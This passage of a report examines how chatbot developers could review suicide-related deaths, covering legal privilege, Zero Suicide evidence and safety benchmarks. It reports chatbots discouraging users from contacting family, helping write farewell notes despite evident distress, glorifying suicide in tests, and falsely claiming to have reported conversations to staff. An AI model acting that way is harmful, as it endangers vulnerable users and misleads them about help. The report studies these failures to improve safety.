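|---|---|---|
| US patient safety organisations | Reports and analyses that a health provider prepares for such an organisation | Medical records, other original documents and, rarely, analyses that contain evidence of a crime |
| England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body | Interviews and other material that it holds for an investigation | Its published report, the hospital's own records and anything the High Court orders it to release |
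| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity and, for unintentional violations, the reporter's licence | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and lawsuits by injured people |

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports to a patient safety organisation, which analyses events from many providers. The act's text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Patient Safety Improvement*, shields covered material from subpoenas, discovery in lawsuits, freedom of information requests and disciplinary proceedings against a provider. Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008) explains that these protections are meant to let providers share information without fear of liability. Mitchell Williams' *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations* says that, according to the courts, a provider cannot waive this privilege. But in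 a criminal case, a judge may read the material privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not available elsewhere.

The limits of the Patient Safety Act's protection are less clear than its text suggests. Kaiser, a large American health provider, tried to withhold internal reports about problems in its kidney transplant programme. A court ruled that the reports weren't protected, because Kaiser had neither written them for a patient safety organisation nor sent them to one. Data that hospitals collect for mandatory reporting is also treated differently (Relias Media, *AHRQ Clarifies Immunity Provisions of the Patient Safety Act*, 2016). Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville argue in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (2024) that courts and lawyers still misunderstand the act. A nurse deciding how much to disclose therefore can't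 be confident that the act will protect the disclosure.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in 2023, examines risks to patients without assigning blame. It can demand documents and require people to answer questions, and the law generally forbids it to disclose what it gathers. The High Court can order disclosure, but only if the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations and to patient safety. Parties to a lawsuit generally can't use its final report as evidence of liability. They can still obtain the hospital's own records in the usual ways.

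NASA has run its reporting system since 1976. It removes the names of the pilots and others who send reports, and it has no power to punish them. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, though it can still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents, so a developer that copied the system exactly would learn about near misses but leave its staff unprotected after a death.

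Legal protection can also exclude families. Wailling, Cameron and colleagues criticise a British Columbia law that protects members of hospital review committees from being forced to testify or produce documents. Families have no comparable protection, take no part in the reviews and do not receive the committee's report.

### What a chatbot developer has to rely on

The American act protects health providers, so a chatbot developer can't gain its protection by setting up a similar review. Once the developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant documents, including staff messages, and a court can penalise it for destroying them. The family's lawyers can then demand those documents and question employees under oath. The developer's main protection is lawyer-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A related rule protects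 documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit it expects.

Neither suits a review meant for learning. According to JD Supra, courts increasingly ask whether a company would have written much the same report in the ordinary course of business. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) quotes a ruling about a data breach at Premera, a health insurer. After Premera's lawyers took over, its security consultants kept the same task and changed only whom they reported to and how they labelled their messages, which they now marked "privileged". A developer that reviews every known death under a standing rule does so in the ordinary course of business, so making its reviews routine weakens its claim to keep them private.

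The privilege also belongs to the company. An engineer who speaks frankly to the company's lawyer can't stop her employer from later telling a prosecutor what she said or firing her for it. She therefore has less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) shows how lawyers can limit what is written down after a cyberattack. It draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with these attacks. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it closely, and one told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Some accepted only a spoken briefing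 or a few slides.

Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One worried that if a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, the next victim's lawyer could point to the other six. Ruth's reviewers considered eight changes and chose three to make first. A lawyer with the same worry would ask them to leave out of the report the other five and their reasons for postponing them. The next review team would then not know that anyone had considered lowering the threshold for crisis resources. Lawyers also limit who may read a report, but Google's method depends on sharing it with every engineer who could learn from it.

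These interviews can't show how common each practice is, and data breaches differ from deaths. But the incentive to write less should be at least as strong when someone has died, because families' lawyers already cite internal warnings.

Fixing a fault carries a smaller legal risk. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was at fault. But California's courts don't apply their version of this rule to strict product liability claims, in which the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Many of the families' suits against OpenAI are product liability cases in California. A developer should repair a dangerous fault anyway, but its staff may be reluctant to write down why.

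### Would blamelessness excuse the leaders?

Critics of blameless review can fairly object that it suits the people at the top. It is reasonable to assume that Marek did his best with 30 cases an hour, but much less reasonable to assume the same of an executive who knew about the target, heard that reviewers were missing threats and spent the money on attracting new users instead. A blameless report might describe that decision as "limited review capacity", which would hide the fact that someone made it.

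One reply is to protect what individuals tell the reviewers, but not facts, logs or corporate decisions. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. The legal privilege they propose would apply automatically after an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would cover communications among the company's staff. The company could share its findings with regulators and insurers without losing the protection. In return, it would have to disclose specified evidence. One version would require it to preserve server logs and similar records and give them to plaintiffs.

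In Marek's case, a court would see the man's messages, the flag, the time Marek closed the account, the target of 30 cases an hour and the executive's staffing decision, but not Marek's interview. This division is workable, but companies could exploit it in at least three ways.

If a court can obtain documents but not conversations, executives have a reason to make decisions by telephone and not write them down. The law or the developer's own policy should therefore require a signed record for every launch and every safety threshold, and reviewers should treat a missing record as a failure in itself.

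Developers could try to hide old documents by handing them to the review team. Under American patient safety law, an original record does not become privileged when a hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. Likewise, an email that warned of a danger before a death should not become privileged, and employees should remain free to take that warning to a regulator.

The third loophole concerns knowledge that exists only in someone's memory. Suppose an engineer tells the reviewers that she warned the executive in a corridor. Even if her interview were protected, the family's lawyer could still question her about the warning under oath, but only if the lawyer knew to ask her. The developer should therefore have to name everyone who took part in the decision.

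Even with these rules, families would lose some evidence that might sway a jury, such as an engineer's remark to the reviewers that everybody had known the target was dangerous. The cyberattack interviews suggest that, without protection, she would often not put the remark in writing, so the loss may be small, but nobody has measured it. Protecting the accounts of people such as Marek seems worth that loss. The case is much weaker for executives, because the public has a stronger interest in knowing their reasons. Executives could give protected interviews too, but their decisions and the reasons they recorded at the time should remain open, and the company should not be the only judge of them.

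### What to tell and offer families

*Humanizing harm* (Wailling, Kooijman and colleagues, 2022) describes the communication-and-resolution programmes that some American hospitals run. The hospital and its insurer tell the patient or family about the event, investigate, explain what happened and apologise. If substandard care caused the harm, they offer compensation without waiting for a claim.

The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted such a programme in the early 2000s. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported that new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. The study had no comparison group, and other changes may have contributed to the fall, but the finding is evidence against the fear that honesty must lead to more lawsuits.

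Claims can fall even when families are dissatisfied. Wailling, Kooijman and colleagues point out that lawyers or managers often represent the people involved, who may never meet. They argue that an inquiry that leaves people unheard can add to the original injury, a problem they call compounded harm. In New Zealand, people injured by surgical mesh spoke directly to those responsible as part of a restorative process. Its evaluators concluded that such a process can meet most participants' needs, though few studies have yet examined restorative work in health care.

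A knowledgeable outsider can sometimes help. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where a seriously ill baby died after surgery. The parents were dissatisfied with the hospital's explanations and threatened to sue. The hospital offered them a conversation with a retired surgeon who had no connection to it, and after he answered their questions, they were able to accept his account of the death. A developer could similarly pay for a family to go through the log with an independent clinician and an engineer of the family's choosing.

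The compensation rule is harder to copy without a settled professional standard. A developer could instead offer compensation when a breach of its own written rules probably contributed to the harm. It could offer counselling and a full explanation regardless of fault. It should also make these offers to injured people who never used the chatbot, such as Marek's neighbour.

An offer can also be a way to buy silence. The family should have its own lawyer, see the facts before deciding whether to give up a claim, and remain free to speak publicly. The developer's lawyers will worry about the apology. In California, a court generally can't treat an expression of sympathy after an accident as evidence of liability, but it can consider an admission of fault. Saying "we are sorry for your loss" therefore carries little risk, but the neighbour needs to hear "our reviewer should have referred the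 case", which could cost the developer a great deal.

### Who should carry out the review

A developer could keep its reviews internal, send them to a confidential body that serves several companies, or answer to an independent public investigator.

| | Internal team | Confidential shared body | Independent public investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Staff know the reviewers but may fear managers and lawsuits | Good if a law protects the reports | Good if a law protects interviews, though a formal inquiry may frighten staff |
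| Access | Full and immediate | Only what companies choose to send | Broad, if it can demand records |
| Independence | Low | Moderate, and lower if the companies fund it | High, if its budget and appointments are secure |
| What families learn | Whatever the company decides to tell them | Usually nothing about their own case | The published findings, but not the private interviews |

An internal team has to do most of the review work, because it can secure the logs within hours and test a fix within days, but it should not judge the company's own chief executive.

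A shared body would be most useful for near misses and for faults that several companies might have. If one developer found that stored memories could discourage users from seeking help, the others could check their own products before anyone died. Such a body, like the trusted third party suggested at the Partnership on AI's workshop, would first need legal protection. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often refuse to give written findings to outsiders because sharing them could waive legal privilege.

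A public investigator makes sense for the few deaths in which the decisions of a company's leaders are in dispute. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, offers a precedent for separating facts from judgments, since plaintiffs can use its factual reports in court but not its conclusions about the probable cause. Aircraft manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, which gives it technical knowledge but makes it somewhat less independent. An investigator of chatbot deaths would face the same trade-off, because few people outside the companies understand their systems well enough to question them.

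An investigator can also lose its independence. In 2025, a review for the British government recommended moving England's health investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. Staff may speak less freely to an investigator whose colleagues can penalise their employer, even if the law keeps the interviews confidential.

All of this except the internal team would need legislation or an agreement between competitors. Until then, a developer can keep two separate documents. The first would be a timeline of facts and decisions, which staff write on the assumption that the family and a court will read it. The second would record interviews conducted under a lawyer's direction. Before each interview, the lawyer should tell the employee plainly that the legal privilege covering it belongs to the company and that a judge may not uphold it.

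## What the Zero Suicide programmes show

After a death, a review can identify what to change, but staff then have to make that change for every patient, including those nobody is worried about. Zero Suicide is a programme for health systems that combines screening, assessment, safety planning, treatment and follow-up with continuous measurement. Health services in the United States, Australia and Britain have adopted versions of it. Researchers have studied its effect on patients more closely than the effect of root cause analysis, but the results are weaker than the programme's name suggests.

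### The seven elements and the care pathway

The programme has seven elements, according to Education Development Center's *Zero Suicide One Pager* (2018):

- Lead. Managers commit the whole organisation to reducing suicides.
- Train. Staff learn to care for suicidal patients with competence and confidence.
- Identify. Staff screen patients and assess those who may be at risk.
- Engage. Every patient at risk gets a plan for managing their care.
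- Treat. Clinicians treat suicidal thoughts and behaviour directly, using methods supported by evidence.
- Transition. Staff hand patients over personally and stay in touch as they move between services.
- Improve. The organisation keeps revising its policies and procedures.

Patients follow a care pathway, a fixed sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. In several American health systems, a patient first answers a written question about how often she has recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting herself. If her answer is worrying, she answers further questions about intent and plans. If those answers show that she is at risk, a clinician helps her write a safety plan, which lists her warning signs, ways of coping, people she can turn to and steps to make her surroundings safer. The clinician may also offer means counselling, which is advice on keeping dangerous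 items out of reach. Treatment and follow-up come next.

### The fall in suicides at Henry Ford

The idea came from Henry Ford Health, a Detroit health system whose mental health division began a programme called Perfect Depression Care in 2001. Coffey and Coffey (2016), in *How We Dramatically Reduced Suicide*, recall that the team struggled to define perfect care until someone suggested it would mean that no patient died by suicide. The division then introduced same-day psychiatric evaluations and drop-in group visits, trained its staff in cognitive behaviour therapy, and worked with families on access to lethal means. It also dropped screening tools whose results staff couldn't act on, and treated every patient with a mental illness as being at increased risk. Later programmes that begin with screening therefore differ from the original in this respect.

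The programme's own researchers published the number of deaths in *An Update on Perfect Depression Care*.

| Period | Suicides | Average yearly rate per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000, before the programme | 13 | 97 |
| 2001, the first year | 3 | 41 |
| 2002–2009 | 15 | 19 |

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that suicides fell by about 80 percent. The numbers are small because the division treated only 6,168 to 10,831 eligible patients a year, according to *Collecting Mortality Data to Drive Real-Time Improvement in Suicide Prevention* (2013). *An Update on Perfect Depression Care* puts the later rate at 16 to 24 percent of the earlier one. That range looks much too narrow, because a standard calculation based on 13 and 15 deaths gives about 9 to 41 percent. The true fall could therefore be from about 59 to 91 percent.

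In 2009 no patient died by suicide, and Henry Ford Health's *Henry Ford Zero Suicide* claims 18 months without a death in 2009 and 2010. Chance could easily produce such a year once deaths had become rare. The average for 2002–2009 was about 1.9 deaths a year. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the probability of none in a given year is:

e^(−1.9) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent.

The probability of at least one year without a suicide in eight years is about 74 percent. The suicide rate had gradually risen back to 20 per 100,000, close to the average for 2002–2009, by the time of WVTF's *What Happens If You Try to Prevent Every Single Suicide* (2015). The year without a suicide was probably due to luck during a period with a low rate, and the programme had not eliminated suicide.

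Chance is a much poorer explanation for the overall fall. At the earlier average of 6.5 deaths a year, a year without any would have had a probability of about 0.15 percent. The growing number of patients cannot account for all of the fall either. If the additional patients had been less ill, they would have lowered the rate even if care had not improved, but the number of deaths per year also fell, by 71 percent.

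Still, the study had no comparison group and only two years of earlier data, and its authors called the result preliminary. Coffey and Coffey were less cautious and reported an 80 percent reduction, but the rates they gave fell by 67 percent, from 110.3 per 100,000 in 1999 to an average of 36.21 during the programme. They noted that suicide became more common in Michigan's general population over the same period, so a statewide improvement is unlikely to explain the fall.

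### Six American health systems

*Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates in Outpatient Mental Health Care* (Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of Zero Suicide. It covers the Henry Ford health system and five regional Kaiser Permanente systems from January 2012 to December 2019. In a typical month, about 309,000 people aged 13 or over visited the systems' outpatient mental health services. For each month's patients, the researchers counted how many attempted suicide or died by suicide within 90 days.

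Two of the systems had adopted the programme by the start of the study. The other four, labelled A to D, adopted it between October 2016 and April 2019. For these four, the researchers used an interrupted time series, a design that compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a change. In simplified form, their model is:

rate = starting level + (earlier trend × months since the start) + jump at adoption + (change in trend × months since adoption).

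The table gives the trends in suicide attempts, including deaths, per 100,000 patients a month. The trend after adoption is the trend before adoption plus the change in trend.

| System | Adopted | Trend before | Change in trend | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2017 | +0.44 | −0.69 (p = 0.04) | −0.25 |
| B | April 2019 | −0.11 | −0.65 (p = 0.05) | −0.76 |
| C | April 2017 | +0.04 | −0.13 (p = 0.003) | −0.09 |
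| D | October 2016 | −0.24 | +0.23 (p = 0.35) | −0.01 |

Ahmedani and colleagues conclude that suicide attempts fell in three of the four systems. They describe the reductions in systems A and B as 0.7 per 100,000 a month, but that figure is the change in trend. In system A, attempts had been rising before adoption and fell by about 0.25 per 100,000 a month afterwards. In system C, the rate fell by about 3 per 100,000 over 33 months, from roughly 30. No system had a statistically significant immediate change on adoption.

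The researchers also analysed suicide deaths separately and found significant reductions in B and C. There were too few deaths in A and D to detect a modest change.

System B's figures are the most impressive but have the least evidence behind them. It adopted the programme in April 2019, so the study includes only nine months of later data, and suicide attempts there were already falling before then. If the rate had kept falling by 0.76 a month, it would have reached zero in about three and a half years, so the trend could hardly have lasted.

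The researchers considered comparing the systems with each other using difference-in-differences, a method that measures whether a rate changed more where a programme began than where it did not. The method is valid only if the rates would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the researchers dropped it because the earlier trends differed too much, as the table suggests. Each system is therefore compared only with its own earlier rates, so any other change around the time of adoption could explain part of the result.

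A change in diagnostic codes also makes the results harder to interpret. American health systems switched to a new set of codes in October 2015, before any of the four adopted the programme. Ahmedani and colleagues argue that staff probably missed more attempts under the old codes, so the true improvement may be larger than it appears. That reasoning works for comparing average rates but not for comparing trends. If staff recorded more attempts under the new codes, the recorded rate would have risen even if patients' behaviour stayed the same, making the trend before the programme look worse than it was.

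System A is the most exposed to this problem. Its fitted rate rose from about 9 per 100,000 in early 2012 to about 40 by late 2017, and attempts themselves are unlikely to have quadrupled. The fall in the rate after adoption is more trustworthy, because staff used the new codes throughout that period.

Overall, the results modestly favour the programme. The most convincing improvement, in System C, is also the smallest. Many of the researchers worked for the organisations they were studying, which is another reason to want a trial.

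### How many patients completed each step

Ahmedani and colleagues also give process measures for 2019.

| Step | Eligible | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 4,674,515 visits | 3,416,904 | 73% |
| Assessment after a positive screening | 128,996 people | 99,098 | 77% |
| Safety plan or means counselling after a positive assessment | 19,528 people | 16,094 | 82% |

Each share is above 70 percent, but the losses accumulate. If patients who missed a step were as likely to be at risk as the others, only about 46 percent of those who needed a safety plan or counselling would have received either (0.73 × 0.77 × 0.82). A manager who looked only at the last row would think that the service reached four in five. The true share may be higher than 46 percent because people who missed a screening could have had one at another visit.

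The table also shows where to improve. Raising the last share from 82 to 100 percent would have reached about 3,400 more people in 2019. But nearly 30,000 people with a positive screening had no assessment. If their assessments had been positive at the same rate as everyone else's, about 5,900 of them would have qualified for a plan or counselling.

### A randomised trial in primary care

The strongest evidence comes from primary care. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (Richards, Cruz and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, October 2024) analysed data from 333,593 patients in a trial at 19 Kaiser Permanente sites in Washington State. Every site eventually introduced depression screening, suicide risk assessment and same-day safety planning, but the researchers randomly assigned the launch dates so they could compare sites that had started with sites that were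 still waiting.

Suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit fell by 25 percent, from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be as small as 0.4 per 10,000 or as large as 2.6. Random launch dates make it unlikely that better-run practices chose to start first. But all the sites moved from the old care to the new, so the result still depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other changes over time.

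The cause of the fall is less clear. The sites introduced care for alcohol and drug use at the same time, and the trial was originally designed to test the alcohol care. Safety plans rose by only 5.5 per 10,000 patients, from 32.8 to 38.3. If those additional plans caused the whole reduction of 1.5 per 10,000, about every four plans would have prevented one attempt, which seems implausibly effective. The alcohol care, the screening conversations, short-term counselling by social workers and chance may all have contributed.

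More psychotherapy doesn't seem to explain the result, since the number of patients starting it fell slightly. The practices did have a lot of other help. Facilitators met with each team for six months, software prompted staff during visits, and teams received weekly figures on their screening and assessment rates.

### Results from Australia and the Netherlands

The Gold Coast mental health service adopted Zero Suicide in 2016 and began its restorative reviews in 2018. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (Turner, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients on the service's care pathway were 35 percent less likely to return after another suicide attempt. These patients were not randomly assigned to the pathway, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their risk. The suicide rate among the service's patients also fell by 23 percent, but the researchers urge caution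 because the number of deaths was low.

The service's process measures showed a problem that the overall results would have hidden. The average number of patients on the pathway almost doubled in four years. In months when the main crisis team had more patients, it completed fewer safety plans, care plans and follow-ups within 48 hours. Counselling on lethal means did not decline in the same way. A manager with these figures can ask for more staff or protect the most important steps before patients come to harm.

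But completing a step does not always help the patient. At the Gold Coast's service for children and teenagers, the share of patients with a safety plan rose from 11 percent in 2015 to 83 percent in 2020, according to *Descriptive analysis of 1,048 presentations in the first five years* (Branjerdporn, McCosker and colleagues, 2024). The study did not test whether fewer young patients attempted suicide as a result.

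Ross, Mathieu and colleagues (2021), in *Consumer and Carer Perspectives of a Zero Suicide Prevention Program*, interviewed ten patients and five carers from the Gold Coast service. Most described their care favourably, but half the patients said that their safety plan was not useful or did not fit their circumstances. A plan might, for example, tell someone to call a helpline when they were uncomfortable doing so. Some patients, who felt that staff were "ticking boxes", held back their real feelings. The sample is too small to show how common these problems were, but a count of completed plans would have missed them.

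The Dutch study *Reducing suicides in mental healthcare* gives reason for caution about outcome measures, which count what happened to people. It followed 13 institutions in a network called SUPRANET from 2016 to 2020. Every six months, each institution received figures on its suicides, recorded attempts and prevention work, so that it could plan improvements. The researchers found no convincing effect on suicides. Institutions that carried out the programme well did no better on this measure than the others.

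However, recorded suicide attempts rose by about 79 per 100,000 patients at the better-performing institutions immediately after the programme began. The researchers considered this a success because Dutch clinicians had been under-reporting attempts. The rise could alarm a manager who didn't know that recording had improved.

SUPRANET was not a fair test of everything in Zero Suicide. The researchers had only two half-yearly measurements from before the programme, too few to establish a trend, and in 2017 they widened the definition of a suicide to include deaths within 14 days of leaving care. Some institutions also failed to distribute the reports properly. Even so, the study covered 1,686 suicides, more than 50 times as many as the original Henry Ford study, and it does not support the idea that regular feedback alone produces a dramatic fall in suicides.

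### The argument over a target of zero

Critics object more to the target of zero than to the care. Sjöstrand and Eyal (2023), in *The phantasm of zero suicide*, argue that nobody has a credible way to reach zero, so failure is certain. They think a promise to eliminate suicide makes a health authority seem out of touch, as a promise to eliminate heart attacks would. The promise also implies that every suicide was preventable, which can deepen the guilt of relatives and staff. They cite Mokkenstorm and colleagues on the risk of demoralisation.

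Sisti and Joffe made a related argument in *JAMA*, summarised in Information for Practice's *Implications of Zero Suicide for Suicide Prevention Research* (2018). They object to calling suicide a "never event", like wrong-site surgery. In their view, the label implies that clinicians have failed whenever a patient dies by suicide, and it makes prevention harder to study without bias. For example, a service that has publicly declared every suicide preventable may be reluctant to test whether its programme works.

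*Rethinking suicide prevention* accepts that the movement introduced valuable practices, such as staff training and system-wide accountability, but warns that it has added to the distress of bereaved families and clinicians.

Supporters reply that zero is an aspiration. Psychiatrists had traditionally seen suicide as unavoidable for some patients. Coffey and Coffey's team challenged that assumption by asking what number would be right if zero was not: "Two? Twelve? Which twelve?" They say the goal inspired staff in a way that a rate per 100,000 never did. They also considered a just culture the most important part of the programme, because it would have been unfair to punish people for missing such an ambitious target. Staff treated each suicide as a tragedy and an opportunity to learn.

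Asking "Which twelve?" is powerful, but it conflates the number of deaths a service would find acceptable with the number it can promise not to exceed. Decent clinicians want no patient to die, but they can't guarantee that all will live. Sjöstrand and Eyal accept that an unrealistic goal can be ethical if it is likely to bring major improvements, but only if it comes with specific measures and intermediate targets. They find that Sweden's national goal of zero suicides lacks both. Sweden's suicide rate has barely changed since parliament adopted the goal in 2008, while rates in comparable European countries have fallen.

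This objection is strong against a slogan but weaker against a health system that tracks how many patients receive an assessment and a safety plan. Those counts provide the intermediate targets the critics ask for, and a service can use them without promising zero suicides.

Sjöstrand and Eyal also point out that prevention has downsides for people who were never going to die by suicide. In their thought experiment, a treatment given to a whole population halves its suicide rate, but about 17,000 people have to take it to prevent one death. Even rare, mild side effects could add up to substantial harm. A chatbot's developer faces the same trade-off whenever it changes how the product responds to everyone.

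### What a developer could adopt

In the American and Australian programmes, trained staff dealt with patients directly. A developer can't offer its users a same-day meeting with a social worker or a visit within 48 hours of leaving hospital, and a crisis number only refers them to someone else. A chatbot could guide a user through a safety plan, but none of these studies tested that, so a developer can't assume it would reduce suicide attempts by 25 percent, or at all.

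Health care is also weak on treatment. In *Zero Suicide*, Grumet and Jobes (2024), who support the programme, say that services often stabilise a patient without treating what made the person suicidal. A developer that copied only the screening and the crisis message would leave out even more than these services do.

The habit of measuring each step is easier to adopt, but the evidence that it saves lives is weak. The Washington trial combined weekly figures with facilitators, software prompts and social workers, so nobody can tell how much the figures contributed. SUPRANET relied more heavily on measurement and feedback, and had no convincing effect on suicides. The best reason for a developer to measure each step is therefore to find out where a safeguard is failing, as the Gold Coast figures illustrate.

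The fictional case of Ruth shows what a developer could count.

| Step | What to count | What happened to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Of messages that clinicians judge to show danger, the share that reach the classifier's threshold | On 14 March her message scored 0.68, just below the threshold of 0.70 |
| Transfer | Of conversations in which a user describes a plan, the share that move to the crisis model | On 28 March her conversation stayed with the ordinary model |
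| Respond | Of replies to users in danger, the share that clinicians judge safe | The chatbot agreed that she shouldn't worry her sister |
| Review | Of cases sent to staff, the share that they assess with the relevant history in view | On 29 March the reviewer saw only ten messages |

The first measure needs a random sample that includes messages the classifier missed.

A target of zero suicides would make little sense for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. About 108,000 of its weekly users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone's risk. The target could also discourage a company from looking for deaths. Because official records arrived two years late, staff at the Henry Ford health system gathered reports from families, clinicians and the insurer and investigated each suicide they heard of. They still missed 4 of the 31 suicides that the researchers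 eventually identified, and state records missed another 4.

Zero is a reasonable target for failures entirely within a developer's control, such as a chatbot falsely claiming it has reported a conversation to staff. For the other steps, the developer has to choose its measures carefully. On 28 March the chatbot gave Ruth a crisis number before it agreed not to involve her sister. If the developer had counted only how often the chatbot gave the number, it would have recorded that conversation as a success.

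## Tracking whether users come to less harm

After changing its product, a developer can measure how the model replies in tests, whether the safeguards run in live use, and what happens to users. Most published figures come from tests, because researchers can run them without knowing anything about real users. Tests are good at finding faults, but their results could improve a great deal while just as many users come to harm.

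### Replies in tests

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could take better account of warning signs that build up over time. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about anything in a user's earlier conversations that bears on a serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited period. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports tests on invented high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39 and 52 percent respectively for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

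These seem to be relative gains, and OpenAI did not give the starting rates. An improvement of 50 percent could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. In the first case, most replies would still be unsafe.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. But progress can reverse. On one of OpenAI's mental health tests, the score of ChatGPT's Instant model rose from 0.251 in August 2025 to 0.944 after an update that October, then fell to 0.883 in the next version, GPT-5.1. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed this by changing the system instructions on its own site, claude.ai. Other companies' products built on the same models might not have those instructions. Anthropic runs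 its suicide and self-harm evaluations without them to see the model's underlying tendencies, so somebody also has to test each finished product.

Outside researchers published several large tests in 2026. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and set criteria for a good reply to each. Three AI judges graded 25 models against these criteria. The best model met 88.4 percent of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Models were good at avoiding harmful content but much worse at calming the situation, where the median score was 46 percent. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the user with help, though most of those replies did offer some way to reach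 a person.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces. An AI model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Each of the 960 conversations ran for 20 turns, and the researchers counted harmful behaviours such as glorifying suicide or discouraging contact with other people.

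| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |

Grok recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations and still did badly, so developers can't use recognition of risk as a measure of safety. The differences between products are too large to be chance, but the exact figures depend on a single judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts rated the definitions GPT-5.4 used, but not its verdicts on the conversations.

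The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, according to Axios' *Study* (August 2026). Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly. But most would still help with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes in the same reply that urged the user to seek support. Sophie Rottenberg's conversations also contained both the crisis number and the farewell note.

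Most of these conversations were short. Nearly all the multi-turn conversations in *DistressBench* had three messages from the user. In the audit covered by Becker's Behavioral Health in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, nine chatbots had at most ten turns with each simulated user, and did worst with those who had psychosis or mania. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that such risks develop over days or weeks, which a ten-turn test cannot reproduce.

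### Safeguards in live use

Much less is public about how safeguards perform with real users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. The company also estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither figure measures how often a particular safeguard, such as transferring a conversation to a crisis model, ran when it should have.

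Hospitals have found it hard to count completed steps. *Challenges of Population-based Measurement of Suicide Prevention Activities Across Multiple Health Systems* (Yarborough, Ahmedani and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem at six American health systems. For example, if a patient at risk should have a follow-up visit within two weeks, it is unclear whether to count a phone call, a visit to a different clinician, or a visit for a different complaint. Safety plans were even harder to count, because clinicians often wrote them on paper or in free text that no search could reliably find.

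A developer's software can log every step automatically, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a completed step, and should do so before it sees the figures. Even perfect logs would not show whether users came to less harm, because a simulated user can't recover or die and a real user's log stops when she closes the app. Safer replies probably prevent some harm, but nobody knows how much. Kelly, Franz and colleagues reviewed the research on chatbot replies in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) and called for studies that follow people up afterwards.

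### How many people a study would need

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, close to the world average, and a developer hopes that a new safeguard will reduce this to 9. It compares users who have the safeguard with users who don't. The size of each group, in person-years (one person followed for one year), is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two yearly death rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the safeguard does nothing. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.00009:

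n = 7.84 × 0.00019 ÷ 0.0000000001 ≈ 15 million.

The two groups would have about 1,490 and 1,340 deaths. With many fewer, a difference of a tenth could easily be chance.

Among users at ten times the risk, the same 10 percent reduction would lower deaths from 100 to 90 per 100,000, and only 1.5 million person-years in each group would include as many deaths. If a more effective safeguard reduced deaths in this high-risk group by 30 percent, about 150,000 person-years in each group would be enough.

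The six health systems that Yarborough and colleagues describe serve more than nine million patients a year. If they could assign every patient to one of two groups, they would need over three years to collect 30 million person-years of data. A hospital group with 500,000 patients would need 60 years. A chatbot developer with a billion users could collect the same amount in one year from 3 percent of them.

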